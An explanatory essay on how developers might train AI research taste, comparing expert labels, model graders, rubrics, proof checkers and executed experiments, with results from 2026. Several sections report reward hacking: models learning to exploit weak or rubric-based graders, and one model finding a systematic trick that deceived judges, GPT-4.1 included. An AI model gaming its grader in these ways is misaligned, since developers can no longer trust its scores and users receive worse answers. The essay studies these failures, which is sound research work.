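Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions in TASTE and had Fable 5 classify the main cause of 129 disagreements. About 37% came from misunderstandings or gaps in knowledge. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one didn't know about earlier work, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 5% it was unclear how well the proposal answered its question. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. Researchers valued importance, practicality and novelty differently in 21% of cases, and the remaining 19% had other causes. Judging by these percentages, which depend on Fable 5's classifications, expert disagreement seems to be a mixture of noise, differing values and real uncertainty.

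Clearer proposals, a summary of earlier work and a second reading should prevent many of the experts' mistakes, and averaging several researchers' scores can remove some of the remaining noise. A company should take these steps before it pays for more labels, or it will spend much of its money on labels based on misreadings.

Averaging experts' judgments is less useful when researchers want different things. Suppose idea A scores 5 for importance and 2 for practicality, while idea B scores 3 and 4. A researcher who gives importance 60% of the weight prefers A by 3.8 to 3.4. One who gives practicality 60% prefers B by 3.6 to 3.2. Both give the ideas the same scores, but they would appear to disagree if each reported only which idea they preferred. Developers could collect the separate scores and let each laboratory choose its own weights.

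TASTE has some evidence that models and researchers also weigh these qualities differently. Five leading models' ratings of novelty correlated fairly well with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51), but had little relation to the models' own choices, which followed their ratings of importance instead. Such models may already recognize novel ideas and need to learn only how much these researchers value them.

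When a question is truly uncertain, its label should be a probability. If six out of ten well-informed researchers expect a technique to work, a developer can train a model to give it a 60% chance, whereas a majority vote would teach the model that the answer is yes. Keeping only confident judgments, as TASTE does, makes the labels more reliable but removes many of the questions on which the field is most uncertain. It can also preserve errors that everyone shares. Cortes and Lawrence note, for example, that two committees would agree perfectly if both judged papers by their number of references.

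Even an accurate 60% doesn't tell a laboratory whether the technique works. To find out, somebody has to run the experiment.

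## Can strong models supply the judgment themselves?

An hour of expert time yields about one usable comparison between two research proposals, while a model can grade thousands of answers in that time. If the model's grades were good enough, developers could train on AI feedback and use experts only for occasional checks. Developers already use models as graders in several ways, which differ mainly in how much human judgment they use.

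### Principles and rubrics

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write only a list of principles. A language model then produces the training data from that list, as Ye and Benton (2026) explain in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. The model drafts an answer, criticizes the draft against a principle and rewrites it, and developers train the model on the rewrite. A model also picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and these choices train a reward model. A principle for research might be to prefer the experiment whose result would change what the laboratory does next. But written principles leave out unspoken know-how, and the model may apply them badly.

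A model can also write a more specific rubric for a single question. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a model read 6,872 machine-learning papers. For each paper, the model restated the researchers' problem as a research goal and listed 15 features that a good plan would need. A second model narrowed the list to 10. One goal is to find an automatic way to improve the documentation that language models read before using software tools. One of its criteria, which isn't stated in the goal, is that the system must work out when to stop revising.

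During training, the model is given only the goal and writes a plan of up to 750 words. A frozen copy of the same model then grades the plan. The grader is no more capable than the writer, but it is also given the rubric and a summary of the paper's solution. It first lists the plan's weaknesses, because it was too lenient without this step. It then checks the plan against each criterion and against seven general guidelines, such as giving specific details and justifying each step. The reward is the fraction of criteria that the plan satisfies, with a penalty for exceeding the length limit.

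Twenty-five machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 goals. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and considered 84% of the rubric criteria necessary for a good plan. But they usually found the original model's plans more feasible and clearer to carry out. Nobody ran the experiments, so the study has the same weakness as other ratings of untested ideas.

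Goel and colleagues say that their method improves models "without external human supervision". Nobody labelled the training data, but human judgment still came in through the papers. In a test on a smaller model, its plans satisfied 12.0% of the criteria before training and 29.7% afterwards. When the grader had only the general guidelines, the figure reached 20.9%, so about half of the improvement didn't depend on rubrics from the papers. The other half isn't available for an unsolved problem, which has no paper to draw a rubric from.

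### Making a few expert comments go further

A few expert comments can also train or instruct a reward model that stands in for the experts. Ye and Benton tested this approach on experiment design, one part of research taste. In their task, a model reads a proposal for AI safety research and writes a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment, one that a researcher should be able to finish in about a week.

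The "expert" was also a model, Claude Opus 4.5. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the plans and served as the proxy. A human expert could not have graded every plan, but Opus could, which gave the researchers a standard of comparison. When Opus graded everything, on the order of 100,000 plans, Haiku's average score rose by 18 points out of 100. They measured each cheaper method by the share of this gain that it recovered:

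share recovered = (score reached − starting score) / 18

One version of the method puts the expert's judgment into the proxy's instructions. Haiku writes plans, and Opus grades each one with a written report and a score. Opus then turns ten of these reports into a rubric. The researchers generate ten rubrics and keep the three that produce the most agreement between the proxy and the expert on 960 plans. They measure agreement by whether both place the same plans above and below the average for a given proposal, since training makes the above-average plans more likely.

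Haiku trains for 50 steps, and Opus grades another 100 plans. Training continues unless Opus's average score has fallen by a standard deviation or more. If it has, training stops, and Opus comments on new plans so that the researchers can build new rubrics. These checks are necessary because the proxy's scores can keep rising while Opus's scores fall. This problem, known as over-optimization, was difficult to reverse.

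The other version fine-tunes the proxy to reproduce the expert's reports and scores. In the smaller of two Haiku runs, this version started with 3,000 graded plans and added 1,500 every 250 steps. The researchers could use a fixed schedule because these proxies were harder to over-optimize. They also tried both versions on short stories, with the small open model Qwen3-8B as the writer and Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert.

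| How the proxy learned | Research plans: gain recovered | Short stories: gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No expert comments | 39% | 8% |
| Comments turned into instructions | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer expert samples | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on comments | 100%, with 10 times fewer | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer |

For research plans, the instructions brought no benefit, since Haiku graded at least as well with the expert's original prompt. Even that baseline relied on Opus to show when to stop. Fine-tuning was much more effective, but a tenfold reduction from 100,000 graded plans still leaves about 10,000. If a human expert spent 45 minutes on each, the time Goel and colleagues allowed for a comparison, the work would take 7,500 hours and cost about $1.1 million at $150 an hour. It would occupy nearly four experts full time for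 a year, compared with nearly 38 for 100,000 plans.

The experts can't do all this work in advance. In the story experiment, a proxy that had learned only from comments on the untrained model's stories never recovered the full gain, even when the researchers restarted training from the beginning. Proxies that had also learned from comments on later stories did. As a model trains, it produces new kinds of answers with new kinds of flaws that someone has to notice.

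Written comments were also more useful than scores. A proxy trained only to predict the expert's scores for stories led to over-optimization within 200 steps in every round, far sooner than one trained on the full comments. A company that buys expert grades should therefore probably pay for the reasons as well. However, human experts may be harder to imitate than Opus because they often disagree with one another, and here each proxy copied a single expert.

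### Grading what the grader can't solve

A grader without an answer key needs some other standard. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, assume that it solves the problem itself and approves any answer that matches its own. Suppose a question has k possible answers and the grader solves it with probability c. If its mistakes are random, it approves a right answer with probability c and a wrong one with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). The chance that it scores a right answer above a wrong one, counting a tie as half, is

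½ × (1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1))

With five options, a grader that solves 80% of the problems ranks the two answers correctly 87.5% of the time, while one that solves 20%, which is no better than guessing, does so 50% of the time.

When the team used Claude Sonnet to grade answers to five-option research mathematics questions, the results were close to this prediction. Sonnet solved 27% of the questions and ranked right answers above wrong ones 49% of the time. On factual questions, it solved 57% and ranked right answers above wrong ones 74% of the time. Four models from other families also did much better on factual questions than on mathematics.

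*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a judge model that compared two attempts to fix a flawed answer, one written with a user's feedback and one without. The judge was 15.5 percentage points less accurate on questions where it could not have fixed the answer without that feedback. *S2J* (2025) reports that models often misjudge answers even to problems they can solve.

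But a grader doesn't always have to solve the whole problem. In *Cliff* (2026), two mid-sized models solved noticeably fewer mathematics problems than the strongest model tested, yet still reliably found the first mistake in a solution. Chen and colleagues also exclude cases where a grader can check the units or a single step of a proof. Research plans probably allow some checks of this kind. A model can notice that an experiment lacks a control group without knowing how the experiment will turn out, but this check doesn't show whether the idea behind the experiment is right.

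Another remedy is to give the grader an expert's rubric. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, two models given expert rubrics agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.60 and 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The rubric turns a hard judgment into a series of easier ones. This helps a company that wants to grade many answers to questions its experts already understand.

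Reference answers help in the same way but also cause problems. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that graders without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit, while graders that rely on one may reject correct answers that it leaves out. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), researchers replaced correct references with wrong ones, and grading became much less reliable because the models fell back on their prior knowledge. This could guard against a mistaken reference, but it is a serious weakness if the reference contains a new discovery that contradicts the textbooks.

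Open questions have no reference answer, and current models' scores on TASTE suggest that they are weak judges of research without one. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested whether models could detect flaws introduced into research agents' work. The best judge reached 54.5% accuracy on the agents' use of tools and 47.5% on their final reports.

### Shared mistakes and familiar style

Using several graders helps less when they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often this happens on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Suppose a grader approves answers that match its own, and would itself miss 40% of the questions a model got wrong. At the 60% rate, it would approve 24% of the model's wrong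 answers, compared with 13% if its mistakes were random.

Models used as judges in that study overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. Understating accuracy is the worse error for frontier judgment, because a judge that grades against its own answers will reject a discovery it could not have made.

The usual reply is to combine different kinds of graders. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, cites a study in which a panel of three models agreed with expert marks more closely than its best member did, by up to 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The panel had the full grading instructions, so experts had already decided what counted as a good answer. Less encouragingly, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different type of judge tended to be wrong in the same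 places, though some of those apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters.

A developer can catch some errors without knowing the right answer by asking a model whether a claim is true and then whether its opposite is true. If the model says yes to both, one of its answers must be wrong. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that if several models share a consistent error, there is no contradiction to find.

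Developers can also use a few expert labels to correct a large number of model grades. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can more than halve the number of expert labels needed to measure how good the model is. This limit applies when a company tests its best model and has no better judge.

Models also tend to favour their own answers. This isn't always a bias, since a strong model's answers may be better, and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticizes earlier studies for not separating bias from justified preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separated them by using questions with known answers, and found that much of the preference was justified. The harmful preference, for a model's own wrong answers, persisted mainly on questions the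 model was bad at answering. Letting the model reason at length before judging reduced this bias.

Rewriting ideas before scoring them can remove some of the influence of style on the scores. *TIGER* (2026) trains a reward model on one researcher's taste and then uses it to train an idea generator. Before the reward model scores an idea, another model rewrites it in neutral language, so persuasive wording alone shouldn't raise the score.

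### Training that exploits the grader

Even a grader that is usually right can be a poor source of training rewards, because a model can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics with rewards from a judge that had no answer key. In one run, the judge accepted 57% of answers before training and 91% afterwards, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. One accepted solution correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

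Stronger judges were harder to fool. By the end of training, the weakest judges accepted 99% of the smaller model's wrong answers, while the strongest accepted 47%. When Wang rewarded correct final answers instead, the larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, but the smaller model showed no clear improvement. So for the larger model at least, the judge's rewards caused the lack of progress. Grading against outcomes avoids this problem when they are available.

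Rubrics don't prevent this kind of exploitation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong grader, and had three leading models check the grades. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met and measured what share all three checkers rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. In about a third of all the cases, a criterion required two things and the grader accepted an answer with only one.

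Even a grader that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers. The three checkers compared a model's medical answers from before and after training with the strong grader. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions, but without it they preferred the original model's answers on 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include, and less than 9% to checking facts or penalizing unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer contains than all the ways an answer can go wrong, and this is also true for experts who write rubrics.

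One remedy is to make the rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of the criteria from the grader at each step. This raised scores from a stronger judge by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without consulting a better grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without it. As the model learned what the rubric required, these answers became more likely. With the weak grader, the likelihood stopped rising or fell partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the checkers' scores peaked. This measure could replace some of the expert checks in Ye and Benton's method, but it doesn't show how to improve the model's answers.

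Having the grader reason more has produced less reassuring results in training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) taught small judges to imitate a larger one, then used them to train other models. Models trained with judges that scored without reasoning soon learned to exploit them, and the larger judge's scores for those models fell. The larger judge gave very high scores to models trained with judges that reasoned first.

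When the researchers read the answers, they found that one of these models had learned a systematic way to deceive judges. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. Using this trick, an 8-billion-parameter model scored about 90% on a creative-writing benchmark, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85%. A developer relying on the stronger judge's scores would have considered the training a success.

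### Who thinks models can do without experts?

Goel and colleagues make the most direct case that strong models can supply the judgment themselves, and they have evidence from human experts that this improved a model's plans. But they leave judgments of a project's novelty and value to the researchers who set its goal. They also suggest that training may mainly have drawn out planning abilities the model already had. Tong and colleagues also conclude that AI can learn scientific taste without paid annotators, but they trained their judge on citations, which come from people.

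Ye and Benton take the opposite view of tasks without easy checks, writing that training on them "will require expert human supervision". They want to use less of this supervision because they expect it to become more expensive as models' answers grow more complex. In an informal essay, anruigu (2026) warns that a model and a judge that train together can become an echo chamber. When learning to write memes, for example, they might settle on random absurdity, which is easy to produce and score, and drift away from what people find funny. anruigu suggests bringing in human judgments periodically, especially when the model is uncertain.

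These positions are closer than they sound, because Goel's team and Ye and Benton both found that a model's own grading helps at first and then stops helping. In Goel's main experiment, the grader's scores kept rising after about step 120, but scores from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, began to diverge from them, so the team used the version from step 100. A company training the most capable model has no stronger model to check against, and Goel and colleagues say it would need human experts for these checks.

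## Can proofs and experiments replace expert judgment on unsolved problems?

A company with no stronger model to check its grader can sometimes use a proof checker or an experiment instead. Either can grade an answer that nobody knew beforehand, even to a problem that experts had failed to solve. In 2026, for example, AI systems solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics and computer science, and software checked many of the proofs line by line.

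### Rewards without an answer key

Developers can get a verifiable reward from an open conjecture by writing it in Lean and rewarding any proof that Lean accepts, just as they can with a textbook exercise. Since nobody knows whether the conjecture is true, they can also pose its negation and reward a proof of either one. The limited information in old texts doesn't prevent this, because the axioms already determine what is provable.

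Other open problems allow a graded reward. For example, a program can count how many pairs among 100 points lie exactly one unit apart. An arrangement with more such pairs can then earn a higher reward, even if nobody knows the maximum.

A yes-or-no check gives no reward to most attempts at famous problems. In October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. Developers could also reward proofs of special cases, which would help when the full proof is out of reach, but somebody would have to decide which special cases are real progress.

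The computing was fairly cheap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the roughly 11 attempts OpenAI made per released result cost $1,100 to $11,000 in total. At $150 an hour, $11,000 would buy about 73 hours of an expert's time, and few experts could solve such a problem in that time.

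### Which fields can check their answers?

Fields differ in how quickly, cheaply and completely they can check an answer. The waiting times below are rough.

| Field | Usual check | Typical wait | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with formal proofs | Software verifies every step | Seconds to hours | Whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended |
| Programming | Tests and timing | Seconds to minutes | What happens with inputs outside the tests |
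| Machine learning | A training run and a measured score | Under an hour for small models, months for the largest | Whether the result holds for larger models |
| Laboratory science | A physical experiment | Days to months | Whether the result holds outside the laboratory |
| Social science | A survey, a field trial or historical data | Weeks to many years | What caused the result, and whether it would happen elsewhere |

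Formal proof provides the most complete check, although tests of computer code often run faster. But the formal statement may still differ from the original question. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) gives an example. The Lean version of OpenAI's matrix theorem covers methods that add, subtract and multiply, whereas the written theorem also allows division. It took someone who knew the field to see that the difference hardly matters here, because a 1973 result shows that division doesn't change the exponent over infinite number systems.

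Only 42% of the 372 results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three of the others, all in algebraic geometry, after finding a sign error. If a model had graded those proofs and missed the error, training on its grades would have reinforced the error.

In machine learning, chance affects the results of experiments. Suppose one training method is better than another by half a percentage point, but random variation typically moves each result by one point. If researchers run each method once, the worse one will score higher 36% of the time. Running each method sixteen times reduces this to 8%, but takes sixteen times as much compute.

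Social science comes last because researchers can rarely repeat an event under different conditions. They can't observe the same country in the same year both with and without a policy, for example. This may be why developers who want a model to judge social science turn to substitutes such as journal rankings.

### Five results from 2026

In each of these cases, a model produced an idea and somebody or something else checked it.

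| Result | Who chose the problem | Who produced the idea | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | Paul Erdős, in 1946 | An internal OpenAI model | Nine outside mathematicians |
| Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | Earlier mathematicians, and Akhil Mathew suggested asking the AI | Claude Fable, working with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic | Direct calculation and two proof checkers |
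| Exact exponent of matrix multiplication | Researchers in algebraic complexity, since 1969 | An internal OpenAI model | Lean, and mathematicians who re-proved the upper bound |
| Fast minimum spanning tree algorithm | Computer scientists, decades ago | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song |
| New proteins that bind chosen targets | OpenAI | GPT-6.2, with help from specialized biology models | Laboratory tests |

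The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős's arrangements, based on square grids, give about

n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. The second term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and OpenAI notes that most mathematicians believed these grids were essentially the best possible. The model found arrangements in which the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. Alon, Bloom and colleagues, the nine mathematicians, wrote a shorter version of the proof and traced its crucial ideas to earlier work in number theory. The tools were not new, as Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* points out, but nobody seems to have applied them to this problem.

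The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions that turn n numbers into n new ones using polynomials. Near any point, such a function stretches or shrinks space by an amount called its Jacobian determinant. The conjecture states that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial function can undo the first. A reader can easily check the counterexample in three dimensions by working out the determinant, then substituting two different points that produce the same output, which means that no function can recover the original point. Alpöge announced it on July 20, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified it with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Lean checks appeared the same day. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's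 new, that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

The matrix multiplication problem is to find how fast the number of arithmetic operations must grow with n when multiplying two n × n tables of numbers. The school method takes about n³ operations. In 1969, Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to 2.81, and by 2024 others had reached about 2.371. The exponent can't be below 2 because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. OpenAI's model proved that it is 9/4, or 2.25. In October the model found a method that achieves this exponent, and Maier reports that several mathematicians have since proved this result in other ways. In November the model proved that no method can do better.

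A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. The best earlier algorithm that didn't rely on chance took time proportional to n × α(n), where α grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network anyone could build. The new algorithm removes that factor. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years on the problem. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Khanna and his co-authors wrote that AI "entirely generated" the main ideas. They verified the proof, then simplified it.

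The protein designs had to pass a physical test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes evidence of binding for all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News' summary of a report in *Nature*. If each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, a laboratory that tested 20 would have a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. The designs that failed are also useful for training, since published papers leave out most failures. However, a protein that binds its target may still be useless as a drug.

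### What the proofs show about expertise

Two of these results contradict what most specialists believed. A reward model trained on specialists' opinions in 2025 would have learned that square grids were essentially optimal and that the matrix exponent was probably 2, so it would have given low scores to the research directions that turned out to be right. A proof checker's verdict doesn't depend on what specialists expect, which is its main advantage over any panel of judges.

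The models also did more than search through many candidates. About a fifth of OpenAI's 372 results are counterexamples, and most of the rest are general proofs. One of these proofs concerns the number of colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. In 2018, Aubrey de Grey showed that four colours are not enough, using a network of 1,581 points. When OpenAI's model showed that five are not enough either, Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, first assumed it had found a larger network. The model had instead proved that any five-colouring could be turned into a more regular one, and that no such regular colouring can exist. Choosing that approach takes the sort of judgment that mathematicians usually attribute to experience.

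Rewarding finished proofs can train this judgment. A long proof requires many choices about which intermediate result to aim for, and good choices make the proof more likely to pass. Training then reinforces those choices along with everything else in the successful attempt. A model can therefore learn from outcomes the part of research taste that concerns how to attack a given problem, although it is unclear from OpenAI's results how much of its model's skill came from such training.

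Experts still contributed in other ways, mostly through what they had already published. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes an AI proof that started where his own paper had stopped. He guesses that specialists in other areas collectively knew the techniques it added. The model's advantage was that it could draw on both his field's literature and theirs.

People also chose nearly all the problems. Famous open problems reflect decades of human judgment about what matters, and AI companies benefit from that judgment without paying for it. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of Valiant's conjecture on the same day. The conjecture is an algebraic relative of P versus NP, the question of whether problems with easily checked solutions are also easy to solve. Both companies were working from the same public list of important questions.

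A model could perhaps compile such a list. Leech and colleagues found 90 of the solved problems in the top 500 of an AI-made ranking. But that ranking covers questions people had already asked, and AI systems probably learned which ones matter from what mathematicians wrote about them.

An important result is also hard to recognize when nobody asked for it. On the way to the matrix theorem, OpenAI's model proved a lower bound on the work needed to tell whether all the items in a list are different. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this settled a question from the 1970s, and that two mathematicians outside OpenAI had to point it out. Lean checks important and trivial theorems in the same way.

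### Is solving problems only a proxy?

In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but in their declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they called problem solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of understanding because people could do it only by finding new ideas, which others then studied and simplified over years. If machines produce answers much faster than people can absorb them, solving problems may stop being a good measure of understanding.

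Gowers (2026) gives an example in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and failed, but he noticed a pattern in the powers of whole numbers. The differences between the consecutive cubes 1, 8, 27 and 64 are 7, 19 and 37. The differences between those are 12 and 18, which differ by 6, or 3 × 2 × 1. Similarly, taking differences n times for nth powers always gives n!. His attempt would have scored zero under a reward for solving the problem.

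The early reactions to OpenAI's proofs support the medallists' concern. Moshkovitz had worked for years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that when OpenAI released a proof with a Lean certificate, Moshkovitz found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help. A reward that depends only on whether a proof is valid does not train a model to explain the proof well.

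The best answer to the declaration comes from the mathematician M. Levent Doğan, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but points out that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish. He also doubts that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems without improving at the rest of mathematics. In the same publication, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind adds that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they do not fully understand.

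Some evidence supports Doğan. When Moshkovitz couldn't find a clear statement of one part of the proof, she asked GPT-6 Astra, which assembled it from claims scattered through the paper. The AI proof of the unit distance result also gave experts new ideas. According to Smithsonian magazine, mathematicians later used similar techniques to solve another of Erdős's problems, the sum-product conjecture. One of them, Thomas Bloom, said that knowing something might be possible makes people try harder.

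Developers could try to reward understanding more directly, for example by giving a model's explanation to a weaker model and measuring how many related problems the weaker model can then solve. An unreadable proof would score badly even if every line were correct. The score would still be a proxy for understanding, but it would be closer to what the medallists want than a count of solved problems.

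### Learning from experiments that others ran

Experimental fields have no proof checker, but their papers contain millions of results from experiments already run. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used these results to train a model to predict which of two machine-learning ideas would work better, such as two methods for getting around a chatbot's safety rules. The label for each pair is the idea that performed better on the same benchmarks, so unlike a citation count, it reflects how well the ideas worked.

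The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 pairs of ideas and let it look up related papers. They tested it on 1,585 pairs published after the original model's training data ended, and it chose the better idea 77% of the time. OpenAI's o3, a strong model at the time, did no better than guessing, even with the same search tool. In language processing, where 25 experts also made predictions, the trained system was right 64.4% of the time and the experts 48.9%. Since the experts did about as well as guessing, their opinions would have been almost useless as labels for these pairs.

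The system's accuracy fell from 77% to 63.6% on unpublished ideas, including some proposed by an AI agent. For a choice with even odds, a prediction that is right 77% of the time removes about 22% of the uncertainty, while one that is right 63.6% of the time removes only about 5%. One possible reason for the drop is that researchers usually publish a new method when it beats the old ones, so a model can learn to spot the method that a paper was written to promote, though the team checked that the system wasn't relying on simple cues such as an idea's complexity. The unpublished pairs may also have been harder.

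A predictor like this could still help a laboratory decide which ideas to test first, but an idea generator trained only on its scores could learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes.

### Rewarding ideas by running them

The alternative is to run each idea and use the result as the reward. Until recently this took too much human work. When Si and colleagues had researchers carry out 43 ideas, each project took about 100 hours. In Kanke's study, AI agents did the work, and the experiments took at most 311 hours in total on a single graphics processor, or less than $1,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour.

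In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that automatically turns a model's written ideas into code and runs it. Its two tasks were to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible and to improve a model's mathematical reasoning with further training. People chose both tasks and decided how to measure success.

The team first tried evolutionary search, in which a model uses the results of earlier ideas to generate new ones but doesn't itself change. Within ten rounds, this cut the training time on the first task from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 and raised accuracy on the second from 48.0% to 69.4%. But the models often stopped finding improvements early.

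The team then used the results as rewards to train the model that proposed the ideas. Its average idea improved, but its best ideas did not, because it settled on a few simple changes that worked reliably. In a hypothetical case, a small adjustment that always reaches 50% accuracy would earn an average reward of 50, while a bold idea that reaches 70% one time in ten, and otherwise crashes and scores zero, would average 7. Training would favour the adjustment, although a laboratory that can run ten experiments and keep the best would prefer the bold idea. Rewarding only the best result in each group of attempts might correct this.

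Delay is harder to reduce than cost because each training step has to wait for the results of the previous one. If every step tests eight ideas for 36 minutes each, 1,000 steps take 4,800 hours of machine time. Eight machines working in parallel would still need 600 hours, or 25 days, and more machines would not shorten the wait for each result. An AI company could easily accept 25 days, but if each test were a laboratory experiment that takes three months, even 100 steps would last 25 years.

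## How does the research taste of current models compare with that of experts?

When each experiment takes months, a laboratory can test only a few ideas, so it has to choose and design its experiments well. By late 2026, the best models designed some kinds of study better than experts. They interpreted results less carefully, and there is little evidence that they choose better problems.

### Designing experiments for a fixed goal

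The most detailed comparison is TasteVal, in which Jaffe and Sherburn set eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. They keep the tasks secret so that models can't train on them, but they published one that they didn't use. In that task, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of raw web text in nine languages and selects 500 million to train a small language model. The score is an average that weights all nine languages equally. An equal split would give each language about 55.5 million tokens, but the pool contains only about 12 million tokens of Zulu. The researcher could repeat the Zulu text four or five times or give Zulu a smaller share, and must also decide how much effort to spend filtering out menus and spam.

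The test separates taste from programming skill by having the person or model taking it only describe experiments. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Nobody tells the agent whether it is working for a person or a model. Another model checks that each description doesn't leave research decisions to the coding agent.

Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, an Nvidia graphics processor. The team recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field beforehand, and they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Each model's result is averaged over six attempts at each task, so the comparison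 favours the humans.

The result is a compute multiplier:

multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time, to reach the same score

Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so the team compares them at the score where the weaker one finished. If the expert takes all 40 hours to reach a final score that the model reaches after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. If the model instead finishes its 40 hours with a score that the expert reached after 4, its multiplier is 0.1. The team averages multipliers across tasks with a geometric mean, so 8 on one task and 0.5 on another give √(8 × 0.5) = 2.

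Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because there were only eight tasks and results varied greatly between them. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for one by an expert.

### Why the multiplier grew so quickly

GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The leading models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since. But the quality of their final results relative to the experts', ignoring computing time, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

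The two trends can differ because experiments bring diminishing returns. At the steady rate, final scores rise by about 15% in three months. Suppose an expert reaches 87% of their final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 hours for the rest. A model that scores 15% higher than the expert throughout would match that final score after 20 hours, half the expert's time, so its multiplier would be 2. Early in an attempt, when the score may still be rising in proportion to time, the same 15% lead would give a multiplier of only 1.15.

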